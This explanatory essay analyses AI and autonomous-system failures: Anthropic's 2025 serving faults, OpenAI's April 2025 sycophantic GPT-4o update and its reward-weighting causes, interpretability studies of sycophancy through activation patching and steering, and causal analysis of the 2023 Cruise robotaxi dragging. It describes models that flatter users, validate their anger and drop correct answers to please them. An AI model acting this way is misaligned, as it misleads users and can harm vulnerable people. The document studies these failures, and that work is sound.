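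Anthropic's dates rule out its listed faults as the cause of some complaints. Until 25 August, the only listed fault was the routing fault, which affected about 1 in 125 requests to Sonnet 4. Complaints about other models before then must have had another cause, such as chance, higher expectations or a fault that nobody found. The same is true of complaints about Opus 4.1 in September, since Anthropic dates that model's problems to four days in August. Individual bad answers are harder to explain. If Sonnet 4 gave someone a bad answer on 31 August, the cause may have been the routing fault, the output corruption or an ordinary mistake, and they would need the server's record of that request to find out.

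The postmortems also only partly explain why the faults reached users. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip because it needs the capacity, so engineers have to check every change on all of them. In 2026 it promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. But Anthropic does not say in either account who approved the changes, how much time the reviewers had, or whether anyone had argued for keeping the December patch until the new code had been shown to work.

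## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025: causes in training and inside the network

The faults that Anthropic found in 2025 were in the software that ran its models, and the models themselves had not changed. A few months earlier, OpenAI had a failure in a model itself when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people. OpenAI's engineers had no faulty line of code to look for, because a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. They could look for the cause in the training that produced the weights. Researchers can also examine the calculation a trained network performs when it writes a flattering answer.

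### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through flattery or agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says that besides flattering people, the new GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some asked it for advice about their private lives.

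By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday 29 April, gave the short explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The account of 2 May described the training in more detail.

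### How rewards shape answers

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores each answer, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores come from several *reward signals*, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

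For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI hypothesizes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the model writes two answers to the person with the café idea, and each of two signals scores both answers from 0 to 1.

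| Answer | Primary signal | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candid: "Most people dislike soggy cereal, so try a market stall first" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering: "What a brilliant idea, you should open it" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If $w$ is the weight on users' ratings, then

$$\text{total reward} = (1 - w) \times \text{primary} + w \times \text{ratings}.$$

The candid answer scores higher at $w = 0.2$, by 0.72 to 0.58, but the flattering one scores higher at $w = 0.5$, by 0.70 to 0.60. The order reverses when $w$ passes 0.375, although each answer's score on each signal stays the same. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so even a small difference in score can change how the model usually answers.

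The example also shows how changes that OpenAI says "looked beneficial individually" could do harm together. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.2 and each of three changes raises it by 0.06. One change brings it to 0.26 and two bring it to 0.32, and the candid answer still wins. All three bring it to 0.38, and the flattering answer wins. An engineer who tested the changes separately, or even in pairs, would have found nothing wrong.

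The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, which could explain why users' ratings would favour flattery. The person who hopes to open the café, for example, might prefer a flattering reply about his own idea, even if a stranger might prefer the candid one.

### Which ingredient was it?

The heavy flattery went away after OpenAI withdrew the whole update at once. Rolling back a whole version shows that something in it was at fault, but not which part. As Interconnects points out, this update had changed the system prompt as well as the weights. OpenAI changed the prompt again the night before it began the rollback, so some of Monday's improvement may have come from the new instructions.

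Withdrawing the April update didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. So the April update worsened an existing problem, which must have had earlier causes. OpenAI published no measurements of how much the two versions flattered people, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery the April update added.

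OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, sound more certain. They write that teams examined the changes and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. But they don't say how the teams reached that conclusion. The teams may have run an experiment, or they may have picked the most suspicious change from a list.

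A direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and change nothing else. If the new model flattered people no more than the March version did, the signal was necessary for the April failure, but this would not show that it was the only cause. In the example with three changes, removing any one of them brings $w$ back down to 0.32, so three teams that each removed a different change could each conclude that theirs was the cause. To find out how the changes combine, OpenAI would need to train a model with every combination of them, which means eight models for three changes. It should also train each combination more than once, because results can vary between runs with the same training setup.

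Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports any such retraining. Retraining would be expensive, but OpenAI may already have had some of the models it needed. The company says it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of this update with slightly different recipes. If OpenAI kept those versions, it could have asked each one about soggy cereal without training anything new.

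### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The April update's results generally looked good on these tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and general usefulness. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery and its researchers were working on related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

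OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred and how much they used ChatGPT. Users liked the version called HH best and were more likely to come back to it daily. But if the model had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up would record that fault as an improvement. Similarly, the sepsis model's alerts could prompt the orders that then counted as evidence of sepsis.

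The A/B test may also have been one of the causes. HH was one of a handful of finalists and stood out because users preferred it. If flattery wins approval, choosing the finalist with the most approval will tend to pick the most flattering one, even if nobody had used thumbs ratings in training. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility in either account. Retraining without the thumbs signal wouldn't rule it out unless the company also checked how much the rejected finalists flattered users.

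Short tests also miss how people's reactions change with repetition. Someone may enjoy the first compliment but be tired of them by the twentieth. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An average can also look good even when the model seriously harms a few people, because one user in a thousand who stops taking sensible advice hardly affects the average.

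OpenAI says that some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release told it that the model "felt" slightly off. By its account, they didn't name sycophancy as the problem in their formal testing, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that HH had seemed too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. This difference matters for judging the decision to ignore the warning.

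OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease because the results from users were good. It now calls this the wrong decision. It has promised to block releases based on testers' impressions even when the metrics look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. This may well be sensible, but we can't tell from one bad release how reliable the testers are, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A structural explanation would address why a company that tracked how many people returned each day gave so much weight to the users' results.

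### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less serious problem to a reward, and this time it published more evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched.

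The first clue came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, which came with instructions to be playful with language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per response as other responses. But the instructions alone might have caused this, or people who choose a nerdy chatbot might ask it about fantasy games more often.

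OpenAI then examined the reward signal it had used to train the Nerdy personality. It compared the scores of answers the model had written to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the answers with creature words tended to score higher. Since the tasks were the same, the users' taste in games can't explain the difference. The answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways too, but training would still have encouraged the goblins.

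This didn't explain why goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked answers with and without it over the course of training and found that mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in both, although it had applied the reward only to Nerdy answers. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy answers to the others. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, so the habit could also have spread from each model to the next.

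In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Because the model's weights did not change, this tested the effect of the personality's instructions, not the effect of the reward. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. That fits OpenAI's explanation, since GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The best test would be to train a model without the reward. OpenAI says it has removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it gives no figures for the result. If goblins disappear from later models, it will be hard to tell which of the two changes caused it.

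Even so, this explanation has better support than the one from April 2025, because OpenAI measured what the suspected reward favoured. OpenAI could have tested the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal the same way, by comparing its scores for flattering and candid answers to the same prompts.

### Swapping activations

A reward may explain why a model learned to flatter people, but not how the trained model produces a flattering answer. To study that, researchers have to look at the network's *activations*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activations are the lists of numbers, one per token, that each layer receives, changes and passes on to the next.

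Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy this way in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They used seven smaller models that anyone can download, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders see GPT-4o's weights or activations. They asked each model multiple-choice exam questions, first on their own and then with an added sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. By comparison, a model that normally gets 60% of the questions right, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, would choose that answer about 13% of the time.

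For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the team then translated each layer's activations into the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. In Llama, the results with and without the user's opinion were similar through the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the correct answer if it had seen only the question, and the user's answer if it had also seen the opinion. With the opinion present, it never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so "overridden" in the paper's title isn't quite accurate.

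This comparison shows only that the activations and the answers change together. To test whether the activations cause the answer, the team used *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on the plain question and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run it on the question with the opinion added. When the calculation reaches that layer, replace its activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish, and see which answer it gives.

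Researchers often report the result as the share of the effect that the patch restores. If $m$ is a measure such as the probability of the correct answer, then

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{opinion}}}{m_{\text{plain}} - m_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 on the plain question and 0.30 when the user offers a wrong opinion. If a patch raises the second probability to 0.65, it restores 0.35 of the 0.50 lost, or 70%. The shares restored by patching different parts of the network don't have to add up to 100%, for the same reason that each of three changes to a reward can appear to be the cause.

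Wang and colleagues report rates of agreement instead. When they patched activations from the plain question into the run with the user's opinion, Llama's sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse patch raised it to 47%, even though the user expressed no opinion in that run. They conclude that representations in the late layers cause sycophancy.

How much this result means depends on which layer they patched. They chose the layer where the two runs differed most, which they say was layer 32 in Llama. That is the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and everything the model computes has to pass through it, so a patch there can change the answer wherever the sycophancy arose. Similarly, swapping the final command to the grocery robot's wheels would change whether it stopped, but it wouldn't show an engineer whether glare or a lost positioning signal had caused the command. Elsewhere the paper reports the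 largest difference near layer 23, where a patch would be more informative. The best way to find where the opinion takes effect would be to patch the layers one at a time, especially around layers 16 to 19, and see where the share restored starts to rise.

The models might have produced much of the 63.7% by repeating whichever letter they had just read, but copying can't explain all of it. When a sentence attributed the same opinion to somebody else ("they believe"), the models agreed with it less often than when the user claimed it, and the average difference was 13.6%. Both sentences contain the letter, so this difference can't come from copying. Oddly, the models' agreement hardly changed with whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

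Two of the seven models, the older OPT and Pythia, had no training on people's ratings. They also agreed with wrong opinions, so this kind of agreement doesn't require a thumbs-up signal. OpenAI's explanation of the April flattery could still be right, since a reward can strengthen a tendency a model already has from imitating human writing.

### Steering along a direction

In patching, researchers copy activations from one run to another. In *steering*, they add something to the activations to push the model towards a certain behaviour. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) starts with 100 questions in which a user states a mistaken belief. Each question comes with two answers, one that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The model processes both, and the researchers take its average activations at layer 20 for each. They subtract the second average from the first and take the mean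 over all 100 pairs, which gives a list of numbers $d$, called a direction. While the model writes, they replace its activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Dividing $d$ by its length means that $\alpha$ alone sets the strength of the push. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) finds its direction differently, by training a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from the activations of two small models, Gemma3-4B and Llama3.2-3B. It also uses a different measure, the share of correct answers that a model abandons after the user challenges them. A model that gets 80 questions right and then abandons 20 of those answers has a sycophancy rate of 25%.

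Reducing sycophancy by steering a model along a direction may not show that the direction causes sycophancy in ordinary use, because unrelated directions may reduce it too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a direction built specifically from sycophantic answers with directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, which were built without examples of sycophancy. The best role directions reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the specific one in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, though they pointed in quite different directions from it. The paper cautions that geometrically different directions can still act through the same mechanism.

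A direction built from flattering answers can also find only what the researcher already had in mind. *Sparse autoencoders* search more widely. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe them as a way to discover features that a network represents across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of directions:

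$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n.$$

The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of directions, but training penalises it for using many at once, so nearly all the $f$ values are zero for any one token. A researcher then reads the passages where a particular $f$ is high. If they all praise somebody's plans, she might label that feature "praise". The label is only a guess until she sets that $f$ to zero and sees whether the model stops praising people. Even then, the sum only approximates $h$, and part of the behaviour may depend on the part of $h$ that the sum leaves out.

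None of these studies examined the model that failed in April 2025. They used small models instead, and they measured whether a model would agree with a wrong answer or abandon a right one. GPT-4o praised bad business plans and encouraged people's anger, and this behavior may or may not share a mechanism with what the studies measured. OpenAI could study the real failure because it has both the March and April versions. It could give them the same prompt and patch activations from one into the other, layer by layer, to see where the extra flattery comes from. This would work only if the two versions still represent things in similar ways, which is likely if OpenAI trained both from the same base model. OpenAI did not mention any such work in either of its accounts.

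### Can anyone explain a neural network?

Some philosophers think that these methods will eventually explain how networks behave, and others think that "explanation" is the wrong word for anything we could learn about them. Kästner and Crook hold the first view. They argue that researchers should study a large network as biologists study an organism, by breaking it down into parts with different functions and testing how those parts work together. They call this mechanistic interpretability. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers hadn't predicted this from ordinary testing, but it made sense once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

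Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found a group of neurons, spread over five layers and connected by about 50,000 weights, that seemed to detect curves. The neurons might instead have been detecting a few particular curved objects, so the team tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. Then one of the team set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, based on their explanation of the original, and it responded to images in much the same way. This was a demanding test because the copy would probably have failed if they had misunderstood the mechanism.

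Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. He is responding to a 2021 paper by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who hold that no phenomenon is too complex to explain, and that existing philosophical theories of explanation therefore apply to neural networks. The claim is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever caused the output, known or unknown, since every output has a cause. If an explanation has to be a true description that somebody could write down, Páez says, the claim is false.

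One objection is that a model's weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of one model's weights is only a long list of particular facts. This seems right, but it is an objection only to explanations that use covering laws, not to those that describe mechanisms. Páez rejects mechanisms too, because he thinks a network consists of mathematics and has no physical parts that act on one another. The chips are physical, but the same calculation can use different circuits each time it runs. By that argument, though, Anthropic's engineers didn't explain their compiler fault either, since they described a calculation that dropped the most probable token, not the transistors that carried it out. Their account was convincing because they could change one step and see the output change.

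Páez also says that nobody can verify the weights, because there is no direct access to a network's hidden layers and because many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. The second point is true, but it doesn't prevent anyone from inspecting the weights a particular network has. Anyone who has downloaded Llama can read all its weights, and Wang and colleagues read and replaced its activations. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI chose to keep the model private.

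His strongest argument is that even someone who could see every weight might not understand them. Each input passes through many layers of calculation, and the effect of changing one part of the input depends on all the other parts. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to follow every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. They expect some networks to be easier to break down than others, and say we can only find out how easy by trying. The curve detector shows that this approach can work. But recognising a curve is far simpler than deciding how to respond to someone's business plan, and nobody in the studies above has built a copy of a sycophancy mechanism by hand to see whether it behaves like the original.

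So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Páez denies that a true explanation is always possible, and Kästner and Crook claim only that one is often worth looking for. Páez would replace explanation with understanding, which he judges by what people can do with their knowledge, such as saying what would have happened if something had been different. He worries that many such counterfactuals are impossible to verify. That is often true of street accidents, but researchers can rerun a network's calculation with one activation changed.

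By Páez's standard, an engineer who knew how heavily training would have to count thumbs-up ratings to make GPT-4o a flatterer would understand the April failure better than one who could recite every parameter in the network. She would still need to know something about people. Kästner and Crook concede that knowing a model's mechanism won't be enough to predict all its effects in society. OpenAI's small group of test users liked the new GPT-4o, but many other users hated it, and examining the network would not have revealed this.

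## The Cruise crash of October 2023: testing what would have changed the outcome

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Investigators could not rerun the accident, so they had to work out from the car's logs what would have happened if it had braked sooner or stayed where it first stopped.

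Most of the evidence comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published both, but the public copy omits much of Exponent's analysis to protect business secrets. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into a single timeline. Koopman, who works on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

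### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

At 9.29 pm, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car nearer the kerb. The light turned green and both set off towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman then stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car touched her.

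| Time | On the road | Cruise car's speed | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph | Classifies her as a pedestrian, then predicts that she will be clear in time |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in front of the Nissan | 15 mph | Her predicted path and the Nissan's fit a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
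| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph | Still classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph | Doesn't brake |
| −0.25 | | 19.1 mph | Detects "occupied space" and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
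| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 | Chooses to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moves off and drags her | Up to 7.7 mph | Doesn't recognise her legs |
| 5.8 | | | Finds that the wheels are turning at different speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops 20 feet further on | 0 | |

The car came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that she survived with severe injuries and that the Nissan's driver fled.

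Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver". That is true of both the impact and the dragging, but it would still be true if the Cruise car had had no brakes. To learn anything about the car, an investigator has to ask separately why it hit the pedestrian and why it dragged her.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car hit the pedestrian because the Nissan threw her into its path, and that the Cruise car's failure to anticipate this contributed. Exponent also calculated that the last moment at which braking could have prevented the impact was 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed 6.55 metres ahead. The car sent its braking command half a second after that.

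A short calculation shows how much that half-second mattered. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t$ is the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ is the rate at which they then slow the car. Suppose $t$ is 0.3 seconds and $a$ is 8.8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second, the car would need 6.3 metres and would just miss her. If the command came 0.2 seconds later, the car would hit her at about 11 mph, compared with 18.6 mph on the night. Exponent agrees that braking a little late might have made the impact less severe, but it didn't calculate by how much.

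Exponent says in its summary that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the Cruise car had reacted to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a car that treated the first collision as an emergency would have had about 2.1 seconds to begin braking. The omitted pages may explain the discrepancy.

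Exponent also considered whether a human driver could have avoided her. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a hazard they expect, and braking from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. She was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.9 seconds, but reacting to an unexpected hazard at night takes 2 to 3 seconds, so even a quick driver would probably have been slightly too late. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the car's confident prediction that the lane would be clear, as if the car were better than a person, but judges its braking by what a person could manage, even though companies often say that fast reactions make driverless cars safe.

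Koopman mainly criticises how the Cruise car drove in the seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing, but the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. A rough estimate from the published speeds suggests that if it had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed and could have stopped in about 7 metres, even with the same half-second delay. The car could therefore have avoided hitting her if it had stopped accelerating five seconds before she landed, whereas the software would have had to react instantly once she was on the ground. It is misleading to call the impact unavoidable without saying from what moment.

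### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the car's software estimates which side of the car has hit something and chooses a response. The correct response to this frontal impact was an emergency stop. But the software recorded a side impact, for which the response is an "outermost lane stop", or pulling over to the edge of the road.

Exponent traced the mistake to the data on the woman's position. The collision software uses the last tracking data from before the impact, and she was so close to the car and so low that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg. The data placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the dragging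 and the map error a contributing factor.

Classifying the pedestrian correctly would not have changed the outcome if the software had still got her position wrong. The software had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, but after a collision it treats anything that isn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman describes several ways the car could also have avoided dragging the pedestrian. Its left camera showed her legs throughout, and the software could have kept a record that it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. The simplest way was to wait. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but the car had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped.

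### A small model of the dragging

Exponent's account of the dragging is simple enough to write as a structural causal model. Each variable is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- $C$: the software classifies the impact as a side impact.
- $B$: the map mislabels the edge of the lane.
- $U$: the woman is under the car.
- $P$: the car pulls over.
- $D$: the car drags her.

The equations are

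$$P = C \text{ AND } B, \qquad D = P \text{ AND } U.$$

The first equation assumes that the car would have stayed stopped if its map had been correct. Exponent implies this but doesn't say that anyone tested it.

To decide whether $C$ caused $D$, we need a definition of a cause. The best-known definition for such models comes from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. It has three versions, and according to *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024), they wrote the first two together and Halpern wrote the third alone. The third appears in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Let $M$ be the model, $u$ the background conditions and $\varphi$ the outcome. A set of facts $X = x$ is an *actual cause* of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions.

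**AC1.** The facts and the outcome both occurred:

$$(M,u) \models (X = x) \land \varphi.$$

**AC2.** Changing $X$ to some other value $x'$, while holding some set of other variables $W$ at the values $w$ that they actually had, would have prevented the outcome:

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\, \neg\varphi.$$

**AC3.** $X$ contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

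The symbol $\models$ means that the statement on its right is true in the model, $\leftarrow$ means "set to", and $\neg$ means "not". The set $W$ can be empty, in which case AC2 is the ordinary "but for" test of whether the outcome would still have occurred without the suspected cause.

On the night of the crash, $C$, $B$ and $U$ were all 1, so $P = 1$ and $D = 1$. This satisfies AC1 for the misclassification, $C = 1$. If we set $C$ to 0 and hold nothing else fixed, $P$ and $D$ both become 0, which satisfies AC2. AC3 also holds, because a single variable has no smaller part. The misclassification was therefore an actual cause of the dragging.

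The same steps show that the map error was also an actual cause. $C$ and $B$ play the same role in the equations, so the equations are no basis for calling one the root cause and the other a contributing factor. Exponent may have had a good reason for the distinction, for example that other cars could repeat the misclassification on streets with correct maps. That would justify repairing $C$ first, but it doesn't make $C$ more of a cause of this dragging.

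### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

The but-for test works here because the car had only one route to the dragging. Suppose Cruise had also installed a timer that made the car pull over if it was still blocking a lane ten seconds after a crash. Let $T$ be 1 if the car has the timer and $Q$ be 1 if the timer makes it pull over. The timer does nothing if the car has already pulled over, so

$$Q = T \text{ AND NOT } P, \qquad D = (P \text{ OR } Q) \text{ AND } U.$$

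With everything else as before, the car pulls over at once and drags her before the timer runs out. If the software had classified the impact correctly, the car would have waited ten seconds and then dragged her anyway, unless someone had reached her by then. Under the but-for test, the misclassification therefore didn't cause the dragging, since it would have happened either way. This can't be right, because the misclassification, not the timer, set the car moving.

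AC2 solves the problem by letting us hold $Q$ at its actual value of 0. If we set $C$ to 0 and keep $Q$ at 0, then $D$ is 0, so the misclassification is an actual cause. The timer isn't an actual cause, because setting $T$ to 0 leaves $P$ at 1, even if we hold other variables at their actual values.

Philosophers call this case preemption, because one cause acts before another can. The case is harder when two sufficient causes act together. Suppose a second rule, $N$, orders the car to pull over at the same moment, so that $P = (C \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR } N$. Changing $C$ alone does not change $P$, and there is no idle backup to hold at 0. Under Halpern's 2015 version, neither $C$ nor $N$ is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Under the earlier versions, each is a cause. Halpern comments that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his 2015 version.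 An engineer would conclude from any of these versions that repairing only one rule would leave the car just as dangerous.

### Running the crash again

In November 2023, Cruise recalled its collision software. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 950 driving systems that used it. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that a car might pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian "low on the ground". According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that the old software would have caused a similar collision every 10 million to 100 million miles.

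At such rates, Cruise can't tell from driving whether the new software is better. If the update made no difference and the higher rate is right, Cruise would still have a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without a repeat. Its cars had driven little more than five million miles by the time of the crash. The alternative is to replay the crash.

A replay of this crash could take some data straight from the logs, including the camera and laser recordings, the measured positions of the woman and the Nissan, and the Cruise car's speed, steering and map. A simulator would have to generate what the sensors would have recorded if the car had moved differently. Engineers would also have to make assumptions about the brakes, the road surface and how other people would have reacted.

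The dragging is the part of the crash that can be tested with the fewest assumptions. Engineers could correct the map, run the collision software on the logged data and see whether it still ordered the car to pull over. They wouldn't have to guess how anyone else would have reacted, because the car had stopped for only 0.05 seconds and the woman was already under it. Exponent says it reviewed the logs and video, interviewed Cruise's engineers and calculated stopping distances, but it doesn't mention a test of this kind in its description of its methods.

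A replay with earlier braking is also fairly reliable if the change comes after the Nissan has hit the pedestrian, because in the last 0.78 seconds the Cruise car could hardly have affected where the Nissan threw her. The estimate for a car that stayed at 13.5 mph is much less reliable, because it begins more than two seconds before the Nissan hit her and assumes that everyone else would have moved exactly as they did.

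| Assumption about the other people | What happens if the Cruise car stays at 13.5 mph |
|---|---|
| They move exactly as recorded | The Nissan hits her, and the Cruise car stops about 6 metres short of her |
| The Nissan's driver sees the other car holding back and brakes | Neither car hits her |
| She notices the Nissan and runs back towards the kerb | The Nissan may miss her, but the Cruise car has to stop for her much sooner |

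Koopman notes that the last possibility might easily have happened. All three are consistent with the logs, because the logs record only how people reacted to what the Cruise car did. An investigator can run the replay with several models of the other road users and see whether the answer changes. In this example, the slower car has more time to react whichever row is correct, so the case for slowing down is stronger than the case for any particular outcome.

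### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

Two papers from 2026 automate the search for causes by rerunning a simulated crash many times with different obstacles removed. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use LiteRacer, a simulator in which a neural network drives a car along a track with obstacles. After a crash, they look for a *sufficient explanation*, a set of obstacles that would produce the same crash on an otherwise empty track, and all of which are needed to produce it.

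Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, added the *necessary explanation*. This is a set of obstacles whose removal from the original track prevents that crash, again with none to spare. Let $O$ be 1 if the same crash occurs, $u_0$ the empty track, $u_1$ the track with every obstacle present, and $V$ the set of obstacles. The two definitions require, respectively,

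$$(M,u_0) \models [V \leftarrow 1](O = 1) \quad \text{and} \quad (M,u_1) \models [V \leftarrow 0](O = 0).$$

In one example, a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so they are a sufficient explanation. But removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone wouldn't cause it.

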